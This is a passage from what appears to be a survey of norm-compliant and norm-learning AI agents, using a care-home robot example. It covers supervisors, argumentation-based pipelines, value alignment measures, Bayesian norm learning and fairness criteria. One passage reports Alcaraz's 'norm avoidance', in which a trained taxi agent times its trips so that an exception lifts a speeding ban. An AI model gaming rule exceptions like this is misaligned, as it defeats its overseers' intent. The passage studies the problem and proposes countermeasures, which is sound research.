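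A plain filter removes all three of the robot's options, including standing still, which counts as waiting. With a penalty of 0.3 per breach and 1 point for a delivery, going in is worth 0.7, waiting two steps for an answer is worth at most 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51, and leaving the tray on the floor is worth −0.6, so the robot goes in. A supervisor that counts norms kept minus norms broken gives going in and waiting a score of 1 each, and leaving the tray a score of −1. It would rule out leaving the tray and let the robot choose between the other two. This count gives walking in on Ruth the same weight as a late lunch, though she might consider it worse.

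Penalties can fail even when the agent is able to comply. Before one o'clock, a penalty of 0.3 makes the robot knock. But if the manager later raises the reward for a delivery to 5 points and leaves the penalty unchanged, barging in is worth 4.7 and knocking only 4.05. Alcaraz warns that if the task reward has no upper limit, no fixed penalty can guarantee compliance. To avoid this problem, the agent can estimate each action's future reward and future violations separately. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

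### Neufeld's supervisor and its successors

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, it can briefly eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. The researchers gave the agent a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts, which lowered the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

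The agent could only stop or move in one of four directions, so the supervisor had to identify which moves counted as eating a ghost. At every step, it turned the positions of the player and the ghosts into facts and generated rules such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost is within reach of the cell to the north". The ghosts moved at random, so these rules covered any move that could reasonably end in eating one. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, then determined which moves the norm forbade. The supervisor removed those moves, and the agent took the best of the rest. If none remained, the supervisor chose a "lesser evil" by comparing how many norms each move satisfied and violated.

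Neufeld and colleagues also tried a "vegetarian" game in which only one kind of ghost was off limits. They achieved full compliance there after adding norms identified from the supervisor's log of events. Because the supervisor was separate from the trained agent, they could change the norms without retraining the agent. But as Neufeld later pointed out, the agent could not take the norms into account when planning. A care-home robot of this kind might set off with Ruth's tray at two minutes to one, since no norm forbids that, and reach her door to find that every available action would break a norm.

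In the 2022 version, the supervisor reported violations during training instead of blocking actions, and the agent learned to expect those violations. Neufeld combined compliance with the agent's other objective in two ways, by adding them with weights and by ranking compliance first. Both produced the same policy in a simplified Pac-Man. The size of the punishment made no difference to its effectiveness there, but that result is easier to get in a game with a limited score.

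This version could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations or rank two non-compliant actions by which was worse. The 2024 version addresses both problems by counting violations. It also stores the prover's conclusions in a reusable "normative filter", so the prover no longer has to run at every step and training is much faster. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead adapted a technique from safe reinforcement learning to minimise penalties for violations. They demonstrated it on contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties that depend on time.

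### The Pinocchio pipeline

All of these systems take the norms and their exceptions from a single source. In a care home, the manager, the nurses and the residents may disagree about when a norm applies. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis builds on Neufeld's learning agent and replaces its supervisor with a simulated debate. He named the system π-NoCCHIO, after the puppet who needs a cricket for a conscience. It works in four steps:

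1. A translator turns the agent's raw observations into facts, such as "on the road" or "in service". A language model could do this for images or text, though at a higher computing cost.
2. Each stakeholder has an *avatar*, a set of rules that turns the facts into arguments about whether a norm applies.
3. A judge assembles the arguments about each norm and records which attack which. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. If the norm survives and the agent hasn't complied, the judge reports a violation.
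4. The learning agent updates its separate estimates of reward and violations, and chooses by putting violations first.

In Alcaraz's main example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to let passengers in. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a car park nearby. No avatar rebuts this, so the exception fails and the taxi has violated the norm. After training, the taxi drives on to the car park at the speed limit, with an expected 60 points and no violations, instead of stopping for a waiting customer, with an expected 100 points and one violation.

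A separate algorithm in the thesis extracts the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour, so that people do not have to write every argument by hand. After training, the designers can remove the avatars, which keeps the company's arguments private. But the agent then needs more training to take on a new norm, which Neufeld's original supervisor did not require.

Alcaraz tested the agent on a grid of 100 squares with three norms: keep off the pavement, don't speed, and don't stop on the road. After two million training steps, it scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In another version, a simulated operator sometimes kept the speed limit in force when an exception would have lifted it, and the agent complied. The tests show that the pipeline works in a small world, but they compared only two variants of Alcaraz's own agent, so they don't show that the debate improves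 on a simpler supervisor.

When Alcaraz removed the penalty for time spent before picking up a passenger, the agent earned the maximum score, 140.5, without violating any norms. It did so by waiting until evening, when the avatars treated a taxi with a passenger as late, and lateness lifted the ban on speeding. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. Similarly, if a manager let a care-home robot skip knocking whenever a resident's medicine was overdue, the robot could delay the medicine to avoid having to knock.

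More careful drafting might have prevented this trick, but Alcaraz doubts that it can solve the general problem, since designers have repeatedly missed flaws in their systems. Avoidance is also hard to define. A driver who waits until parking is free is using the rule as intended, while the taxi is using an exception meant for unplanned delays. The rule's wording doesn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in whether the exception is used for its intended purpose. Alcaraz proposes several countermeasures, compares them in small test environments, and notes that they must not block acceptable behaviour.

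### Weighing norms against people's values

An agent can take the purpose of norms into account by consulting the values of the people its action affects. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an early agent of this kind. In the paper's running example, a phone app decides who may see the location of a student, Frank. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to share it with her when he is away. He meets his uncle Harold in Times Square, and Harold forbids him to share their location publicly.

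The agent's inputs are the context, the norms that apply and their sanctions, the possible actions, and the values of everyone affected. Each person gives each value a weight. For example, Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and everything else a weight of 1, while Frank gives pleasure and recognition 2 each, and privacy and security 1 each. Each action gets a rating for how well it serves each value. The agent doesn't have to obey the norms, but they influence these ratings.

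To rank the actions, the agent measures how far each one falls short of the best available rating for each value. It scales this shortfall from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the weight. It then calculates the total shortfall S and the largest single shortfall R. The final score is

Q = k × (S − S_best) / (S_worst − S_best) + (1 − k) × (R − R_best) / (R_worst − R_best)

where "best" and "worst" are the lowest and highest figures among the options, and k sets the balance between the total and the worst case. The lowest Q wins. With k = 0.5, the example comes out like this:

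| Who sees the location | Total shortfall S | Largest single shortfall R | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the smallest total, but it sacrifices Harold's privacy completely. The agent therefore shares the location only with Grace.

Ajmeri and colleagues tested their method, Elessar, in a simulated society of 580 agents, using preferences from a survey of 58 university students. They compared it with following only the app owner's preferences, choosing the most restrictive option, and following the majority. In a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, the average utility of the worst-off person in each interaction was −0.568 with Elessar, against −1.138 with the best of the other strategies. Average utility across everyone was also slightly higher with Elessar, at 1.305 against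 1.276 with following the majority. In a society where most people cared little about privacy, following the majority gave a very slightly higher average, but Elessar still gave the best results for the worst-off.

The agents received everyone's preferences as ready-made numbers, which a real app would have to obtain. Another problem is that the ranking step looks for the largest shortfall on any single value, which may not belong to the person with the largest total shortfall. If only Grace sees the location, Frank's shortfalls add up to 5 and Harold's to 0. If everyone sees it, Harold's add up to 4 and Frank's to 0.5. The agent chose the first option, even though its worst-off person has a larger total shortfall. More recently, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, proposed combining several ethical principles because any one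 of them can give unintuitive results.

### Measuring how far a norm serves a value

Elessar chooses actions one at a time. The manager might instead want to know whether a norm is worth having. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, proposed a way to measure this. They describe the world as a set of states joined by transitions, which are the steps from one state to the next. A norm changes where some of the steps lead. A 20% income tax, for example, changes the state that follows payday. For a given person and value, each transition has a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much better or worse the new state is than the old one. The norm's alignment with the value is

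(sum of the preference changes over every transition of every path) / (total number of transitions in those paths)

where a path is a sequence of transitions in the world with the norm in force.

Suppose the manager introduces a rota that has residents take turns being served first, and Lien judges the results by the value of equality. If there is one path with three transitions, and she rates them at +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3, the rota's alignment is their average, 0.6 / 3 = +0.2. A large world has too many paths to examine, so Sierra and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of paths of a fixed length.

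A score of +0.2 does not prove that the rota helped, because life in the house might have improved by +0.3 per step without it. A fair test needs a comparison, and Sierra and colleagues define *relative alignment* as one norm's score minus another's. Their basic formula also gives every path equal weight, however unlikely, but they suggest using probabilities where these are known. Averaging over people can also hide that someone is worse off. If Mohammed and Ruth each rated a change at +0.5 and Lien rated it at −0.4, the group's average would still be +0.2.

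Once norms have scores, a program can search for better ones. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra developed such a search in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). The designer fixes the form of the norms but leaves some of their numbers open, and the program looks for the numbers that give the highest alignment in a simulation. Their example is a society that collects and redistributes taxes. They also estimate how much each norm contributes to the result and examine whether one set of norms can serve several values at once. The search is only as good as the measure and the simulation. If equality is measured as equal wealth, the program will search for norms that equalise wealth, regardless of their other effects on people.

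### Can written norms ever be enough?

The main objection to this approach, from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is that a list of norms, like an employment contract, can never be complete. The logic makes the problem worse because its basic form permits whatever no norm forbids. A rule-following robot that finds no rule about Ruth's armchair will conclude that it may offer the chair to a visitor.

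Defenders of written norms can answer that one rule can cover many cases. A ban on violating privacy can cover bedrooms, bathrooms and medical files, as long as counts-as statements link each of these to the ban. This saves a great deal of writing, but the definitions can still miss cases. Neufeld accepts that designers may be unable to describe every situation that counts as a breach.

Designers can also repair the list as they go, as parties amend a contract. The vegetarian Pac-Man agent achieved full compliance after its designers read the log and added norms. This approach is reasonable when a robot leaves trays in the wrong place, but poor when it mixes up medicines, because designers would discover the missing norm only after the harm was done.

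Another option is to let the robot ask a person. Courts settle what contracts leave open, and Alcaraz's pipeline already lets an operator switch a norm on or off. A robot could call a nurse whenever two norms conflict and neither has priority, because the program can detect that. It cannot as easily detect a situation nobody anticipated, because it cannot distinguish a missing norm from a permission.

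Language models are more promising because they can fill many of the gaps themselves. A model told to respect residents' privacy can work out that it should close the bathroom door, even though the instruction doesn't mention doors. But if the model gets something wrong, the manager has no derivation to inspect.

The incomplete-contracts argument shows that a list of norms cannot be sufficient, but a list can still be useful. Employers keep writing contracts despite the gaps. The manager can state the smoking ban and the rules on medicines precisely, and she would rather the robot didn't interpret them creatively. But nobody in the house ever thought to write down the norm about Ruth's armchair, so the robot would have to learn it from the residents.

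## How can an agent learn norms that nobody has written down?

A newcomer to the care home finds out about Ruth's armchair by sitting in it, or by watching someone else do so. The robot has the same kind of evidence. It can record who did what, in which circumstances, and who got told off, and must work out from this which behaviour the group forbids. Many rules fit any short record. If a visitor sits in a red chair and gets told off, the home may forbid red chairs to everybody or only to visitors, or the person who objected may just be in a bad mood.

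### Weighing the possible rules

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate rules and a probability for each. After every event, it multiplies each rule's probability by the chance of that event if the rule were in force, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot considers three rules about red chairs equally likely: nobody may sit in them, only visitors may not, or anyone may. It assumes that people sanction a breach with probability 0.9 and sanction permitted conduct, by mistake or out of temper, with probability 0.05. It then sees someone tell off a visitor who is sitting in a red chair, and later sees a resident sit in one without anyone objecting.

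| Rule | Chance that the visitor is told off | Chance that the resident is not | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to everyone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| Forbidden to visitors | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.86 |
| Free | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.05 |

After the first event, the two prohibitions are tied at 0.49 each. The second event, which draws no reproach, breaks the tie and largely settles which prohibition applies. A robot that recorded only reproaches would have missed this event.

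Silence is informative only where people usually react to breaches. If they sanctioned only half of them, the same two events would leave "forbidden to everyone" at 0.32 and "forbidden to visitors" at 0.61. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially across societies. The robot would therefore have to learn both what the people in this house complain about and how readily they complain.

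Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn rules in this way, but from watching others comply instead of from sanctions. Each learner assumes that everyone else keeps to one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If somebody passes up something they would presumably want, a norm is a likely explanation. The learner takes the chance of an action a under a rule to be proportional to

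e^Q(a)

where Q(a) is the long-run value of the action to the person, minus a cost if it breaks the rule. Suppose a red chair is worth 2 to a tired resident and a wooden chair further away is worth 1. Without a rule, she would choose the wooden chair with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27. If breaking a rule about red chairs cost her 3, she would choose it with probability 0.88. Seeing her walk to the wooden chair therefore makes the rule about three times as likely, relative to no rule, as it was before. This inference depends on the robot being right about what she wants. She may just prefer a hard seat.

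Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earned reward by eating apples, which grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a requirement that cleaners clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent watched them, initially considering each of 68 candidate rules unlikely to be a norm. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned norms by trial and error had needed millions. It was this fast largely because it could see everything the others did, had a reasonably accurate model of its world, and had all five real norms among its candidates from the start.

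The learner also inferred rules that didn't exist. By the end of a run with five norms in force, it gave 83% of them a probability of at least 95%, but only 32% of all the rules it rated that highly were real. With one norm in force, only 6% were real. One invented rule forbade agents to move when the river was more than 55% polluted. No agent had ever moved under those conditions, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. The learner also accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule, because it updated the probability of each one separately to save computation.

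The learner made the opposite mistake about a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay and often failed, so the learner ended with a confidence of only 0.4 and tended to conclude that they had no such duty. A robot in a busy care home could similarly conclude that nobody has to answer call bells promptly.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. An obligation applied only to the two agents in a given role, so novices had few examples to learn from. Agents also redrew the set of norms they would follow every ten steps, and often dropped an obligation halfway through.

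### Learning from public punishment

A Bayesian learner has to be given its candidate rules, and nobody can list every rule that a care home might have. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that need no such list. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a situation whether the group would punish the agent in view. The training data cover every occasion on which any agent could have punished another, and whether it did. An unused opportunity counts as approval, so this learner too learns from moments when nobody is punished.

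An agent's classifier also determines its reward for punishing others. The agent receives a bonus if the classifier rates the target as at least 50% likely to meet with disapproval, and a penalty otherwise. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus. The agent gets no direct reward for complying, but it learns to comply because other agents punish it with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while. The result resembles Hadfield and Weingast's normative social order, except that the designers built in the willingness to punish, which Hadfield and Weingast set out to explain.

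Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two games that reward a group for working towards the same goal. In one, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other, agents have to clean up one of two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally produces no apples. In both games, groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one goal and earned more on average than groups without it. They punished about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom they punished.

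Some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, their classifiers learned this pattern and their punishments then maintained it. An agent that enforces whatever it sees enforced will reinforce an accidental norm as readily as a sensible one. A robot that joined in scolding visitors would likewise reinforce the care home's existing norm, whether or not it was sensible.

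In the main cleaning-game experiments, the classifier stopped learning after a fixed period. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but one possibility is that once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped recognising it as something the group disapproved of. Freezing the classifier avoids this problem in a short simulation, but a robot with a frozen classifier could not adapt if the norms in its care home changed. In another test, agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves. They still did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with access to everyone's records. A care-home robot is in the weaker position, because it sees only what happens in front of it.

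### Hints and warnings

People usually show displeasure before they punish anyone. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) studied whether agents can learn from such signs. They use *sanction* in the narrow sense of an actual punishment or reward. They distinguish it from a *tell*, which states what will happen to someone who carries on, and a *hint*, such as coldness towards a person who is coughing in a café. In their framework, Nest, an agent treats tells and hints as forecasts of sanctions. A tell counts for 50% of the sanction it warns of, and a hint counts for 30%. The agent adds these amounts to its reward while learning, a technique called reward shaping, so it can learn to avoid a punishment before it has suffered one. Bystanders who notice the exchange also learn from it.

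In the simulation, 100 agents move between home, a park, a café and a clinic during a pandemic, and 30 of them are infected at the start. A norm forbids infected agents from entering public places, and healthy agents who meet them there may force them into quarantine. Tzeng and colleagues compared societies with no social communication, with penalties alone, with penalties and expressed emotions, with tells, and with hints, keeping the amount of information roughly equal. They report that over 20 runs, societies of Nest agents established norms faster, and their members suffered fewer penalties and were more satisfied.

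Hints are easier to use in the simulation than in life, because agents can interpret each other's communications and every communication is honest. Agents mistake a healthy agent for a sick one a fifth of the time, but they never have to work out what a cold look is responding to. The experiment therefore supports the claim that soft signals help an agent that understands them, but it doesn't show how an agent would learn to understand them. Explicit messages avoid some of this difficulty. *Punish and Voice*, which compared people with simulated agents in a game about contributing to a common fund, reports that punishment increases cooperation when combined with a signal about the norm.

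### Why pointless rules matter

An agent that inferred a group's norms from which behaviours do harm would miss what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls *silly rules*. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits someone else, whereas following a silly rule, such as a dress code, does not. Observers may still be offended when someone breaks a silly rule, and punish them for it. "Silly" refers only to the rule's material effects, and the rule may matter a great deal to the people who keep it.

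One example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock one man who makes his arrows very long and uses bright feathers. A machine that learned to make arrows by copying only what helps them fly would leave out most of this work and break the community's rules.

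Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their model, pairs of members meet repeatedly, and each time an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one of them. The other is a bystander, who either is or isn't the sort of person who punishes. If an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 when she isn't. Membership therefore pays only if more than half of the members punish, and nobody knows the true share. Each member estimates it as

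a / (a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers she has met, plus starting values that express her initial belief. A shaken member might start with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, an estimate of 0.6. If the first bystander she meets is not a punisher, the estimate drops to 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, and she has reason to leave. Silly rules let her see more bystanders at little risk. If she meets ten and six are punishers, her estimate is back at 7.2 / 12 = 0.6.

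The simulation results matched this reasoning as long as silly rules were only a small burden. When members wrongly came to doubt that rules were enforced, around 75% of groups in which nine interactions in ten concerned silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 of their original 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When the share of punishers had really fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already had a good idea of how many people punished, silly rules were just a burden, and groups with many of them shrank or collapsed more often.

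*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) examines a different benefit. Its reinforcement-learning agents gather 24 kinds of berry, and each berry is worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten so many berries that it can hardly tell which kind made it ill. A taboo against eating the poisonous kind can solve this problem, because the punishment comes sooner than the illness.

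One set of groups had no taboo, another had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that broke a taboo appeared to the others in a different colour. Any agent that was punished lost 35 points, while the punisher gained a net 15 if the target was a marked offender and lost 20 if the target was innocent. The taboo on the poisonous berry helped, and adding the taboo on the harmless berry made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more stably, and improved results in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues published a later version as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

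The second taboo probably helps because it gives each agent more offenders to practise on as it learns from raw images how to recognise them and aim the beam. The game marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents did not have to work out the rules or find a motive for enforcing them. The experiment shows that a pointless rule can help a group learn to enforce rules in general, but not that an agent can discover which rules a group has or that a care home would benefit from more pointless rules.

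According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent learning norms is likely to make two errors if it treats all enforced rules alike. It will misjudge what rules to expect elsewhere, because dress codes can vary for no reason, while rules about dangerous driving usually vary for a reason. It will also set the wrong priorities when it can't follow every rule. During a fire, for example, a robot that gave the dinner dress code the same priority as the rule about keeping exits clear might stop to look for someone's tie.

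### Language models in an unfamiliar group

A language model's training data already covers norms about things like dress and dangerous driving. If the model behaves well in a new group, an observer can't easily tell whether it has learned the group's norms or is reproducing similar ones from its training. To avoid this problem, Wynn and colleagues in 2026 invented silly norms that a model could not have encountered as norms before. They wanted to measure *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust.

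One experiment used 48 norms written for a small debating community of language-model agents. Some required a symbol, a fixed phrase or a certain length. Others used made-up words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". Two background agents, both running OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, knew the norm and followed it, but the newcomer, Google's even smaller Gemma 3 4B, did not know it. All three worked on difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, where seeing the others' reasoning helps the newcomer answer correctly. If the newcomer's message satisfied the norm, the background agents shared their reasoning with it. If not, they sent an unhelpful reply such as "No response." Across 50 questions, the newcomer moved from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

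In the baseline condition, the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It largely failed to pick up the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem. Part of the reason may be that the prompts printed in the paper told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart a discussion if others avoided it, but did not mention that the community might have a norm. The baseline therefore tested both whether an agent would suspect a hidden rule and whether it could find one.

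Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a separate component that infers the norm and edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** shows a language model past conversations and asks it to make the newcomer's message consistent with them, without stating any rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the norm from the conversations, then edits the message to fit.
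- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the norm with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the difference.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the norm to be and what each background agent seems to believe, then combines them into a revised guess.

All four designs could help, but their success depended heavily on the language model they used. Averaged over designs and norms, messages followed the norm at a rate of 0.685 with Gemma 4 31B, 0.358 with Qwen3 8B and 0.345 with GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best design on average, at 0.614. Infer + Edit ranged from 0.059 with Qwen to 0.633 with Gemma, probably because a wrong description of the norm affects every later edit. Making the Theory of Mind module more elaborate barely helped. In a test on six norms with Qwen, adding guesses about what others think the newcomer believes raised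 its score from 20.0% to 21.1%.

The kind of norm mattered too. Rules that needed one small insertion had an average rate of 0.608, against 0.317 for rules that governed the whole message and 0.172 for rules that required a word an exact number of times. With Qwen inside it, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" at a rate of 0.620 when the norm required that, but managed only 0.016 when the required word was "zorbax". No theory of norms would predict this difference. It suggests that the modules respond to how easily a model produces a particular string of text. (The paper's discussion and its table of individual norms give different rates for some of the same norms, so the ranking is safer than the exact figures.)

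The prompts affected these scores as well. The Theory of Mind module's prompt stated that the norm concerned surface features such as symbols and formatting, a clue that no real community would supply. The Contrastive module's editing prompt called for plain text with no special characters, although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji, which may explain some of its zero scores.

### Copying too much

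In the experiments so far, the norm was the background agents' only regular habit. Wynn and colleagues next gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent wrote in lowercase and another used exclamation marks everywhere. A competent newcomer would adopt the smiley face and ignore the other habits.

The modules copied both the norm and the habits, and those that followed the norm better also tended to copy more of the habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module found it, but its description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", and included an invented purpose for all four, such as marking paragraphs. In another case the norm was to include a star, and the Contrastive module inferred that every message had to contain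 "velmish". Modules that took account of sanctions copied somewhat fewer of the habits, but still copied some.

Direct Edit's prompt encouraged this by calling for consistency with the patterns in past conversations. The Contrastive module's prompt doesn't explain the same problem, because it defined a norm as behaviour whose omission leads to exclusion and called for the minimal rule that explained the evidence.

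Copying can be sensible for someone who doesn't yet know which behaviours matter. Young children also imitate unnecessary actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they do it less when they have something to lose by it. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying a disadvantage. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits would run out of room for the norm and the answer.

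Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50%. The drop was especially large for the combinations that had copied most before. Wynn and colleagues conclude from this that the agents kept copying despite the penalty. This is the most natural reading, but the evidence is indirect. Transcripts full of sonnets may also have made the norm harder to find, which would lower the scores of even a module that copied nothing. The experiment also used small models for the newcomer and its community, and only one kind of task, so it can't establish how the strongest current models would do. It does show that a high rate of norm-following is poor evidence that an agent knows which behaviour is the norm.

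### When the record misleads

All of these methods assume that an agent can tell, at least roughly, which behaviour caused a sanction. Suppose the visitor in the red chair was also wearing muddy boots. The reproach fits a rule about chairs and a rule about boots equally well, and the robot can't tell which is right until it sees someone sit in the red chair with clean boots. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future agents should ask whether a response would still have been sanctioned if it had left out a particular behaviour. In a debate, a newcomer can test this by leaving out one behaviour at a time. The robot could run similar tests in the lounge, but it would annoy people every time it guessed wrong.

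Delay makes the problem worse. If Ruth turns cold at dinner because of something that happened at breakfast, the robot has a whole day's actions to consider. The simulations mostly avoid this by keeping the evidence visible. Agents in the games of Vinitsky and colleagues change colour according to what they last planted, cleaned or ate, which the researchers compare to a child with chocolate on its face. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, an offender stays marked until another agent punishes it. The care home's residents carry no such marks, so good results in these games are weak evidence of how well the methods would work when disapproval comes hours later.

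The people who sanction may also be unreliable. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is just people being less friendly to someone whose unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad. It cites evidence that angry people punish more than happy ones, even when something unrelated caused their mood. Agents in the berry-planting game also have a selfish reason to punish, because a frozen rival can't compete for food.

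A Bayesian learner can allow for occasional bad temper, as the example did with its 0.05 chance of an undeserved reproach, but that allowance doesn't protect it in the same way from a consistent bias. Suppose that after the two events in the table, Lien sits in a red chair and a member of staff tells her off. Lien is a resident, so this was very unlikely under the rule about visitors. The probability the robot assigns to the chairs being forbidden to everyone rises from 0.09 to 0.64, although the staff have objected only to visitors and to Lien. If the robot also tracked who did the scolding, it could learn to discount one hostile person. If all the staff scolded her, it would correctly conclude that the house has a rule against Lien using the chairs. Whether it should follow such a rule is a moral question that it can't settle from a record of sanctions.

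An agent that has found the right rule may not know what the rule is for, which leaves it no good way to tell when to make an exception or when the rule is no longer needed. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on older material, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, may perpetuate norms that people have since dropped. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that people, unlike their agents, reason about the function of norms and adapt them to new circumstances. A robot that can talk has an advantage over the agents in the orchard because it can ask Ruth why nobody else sits by the window. Learning that she has no reason would also be useful.

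## Which fairness criteria can be put into an agent's objective?

A robot that had learned every norm in the care home would still face choices that the norms don't cover. If it has a free afternoon, no rule settles how much of it goes to Mohammed, Ruth and Lien. Designers who want it to divide its time fairly need a fairness criterion, a rule that ranks the possible divisions, in a form that a program can calculate. Suppose the robot has three plans for the afternoon, and these numbers describe how much each resident would benefit:

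| Plan | Mohammed | Ruth | Lien |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 4 |

All three plans are *Pareto efficient*, which means the robot has no other plan that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Efficiency is a weak criterion, as Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, because giving everything to one person is usually efficient too.

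### Formulas for ranking the plans

Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the benefits of n people. The *utilitarian sum* is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

It ranks plan A first, with 21 points. It would also rank a division of 101 and 0 above a division of 50 and 50.

*Maximin* looks only at the worst-off person:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

It ranks plan B first, since nobody gets less than 5. But it treats (5, 5, 5) and (9, 5, 5) as equally good, although the second makes one person better off and nobody worse off. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, so it ranks (9, 5, 5) higher. Leximin is awkward for a learning agent, which needs a single number to maximise. Endriss notes that no formula can express leximin as a single number for all possible benefits, though a weighted sum approximates it if the weights fall steeply from the worst-off person upwards.

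*Nash welfare* is the product of everyone's benefits:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The product is highest for plan C, at 9 × 6 × 4 = 216. Switching plans changes the product according to how much each person gains or loses relative to what they had. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) calls an outcome *proportionally fair* if these proportional changes add up to zero or less for every possible switch. Plan C meets this test. If the robot switched from C to A, Mohammed and Ruth would each gain a third of what they had, but Lien would lose three quarters, for a total of about −0.08. A switch to B would total −0.36.

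The *generalised Gini welfare function* gives more weight to people who are worse off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

where u₍₁₎ is the smallest benefit, u₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The weights are positive, decrease from w₁ to wₙ and add up to 1. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, plan C scores (4 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 9) / 7 = 5.29.

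Finally, the *Gini index* measures inequality alone:

G = (sum of the gaps between every pair of people) / (n × total benefit)

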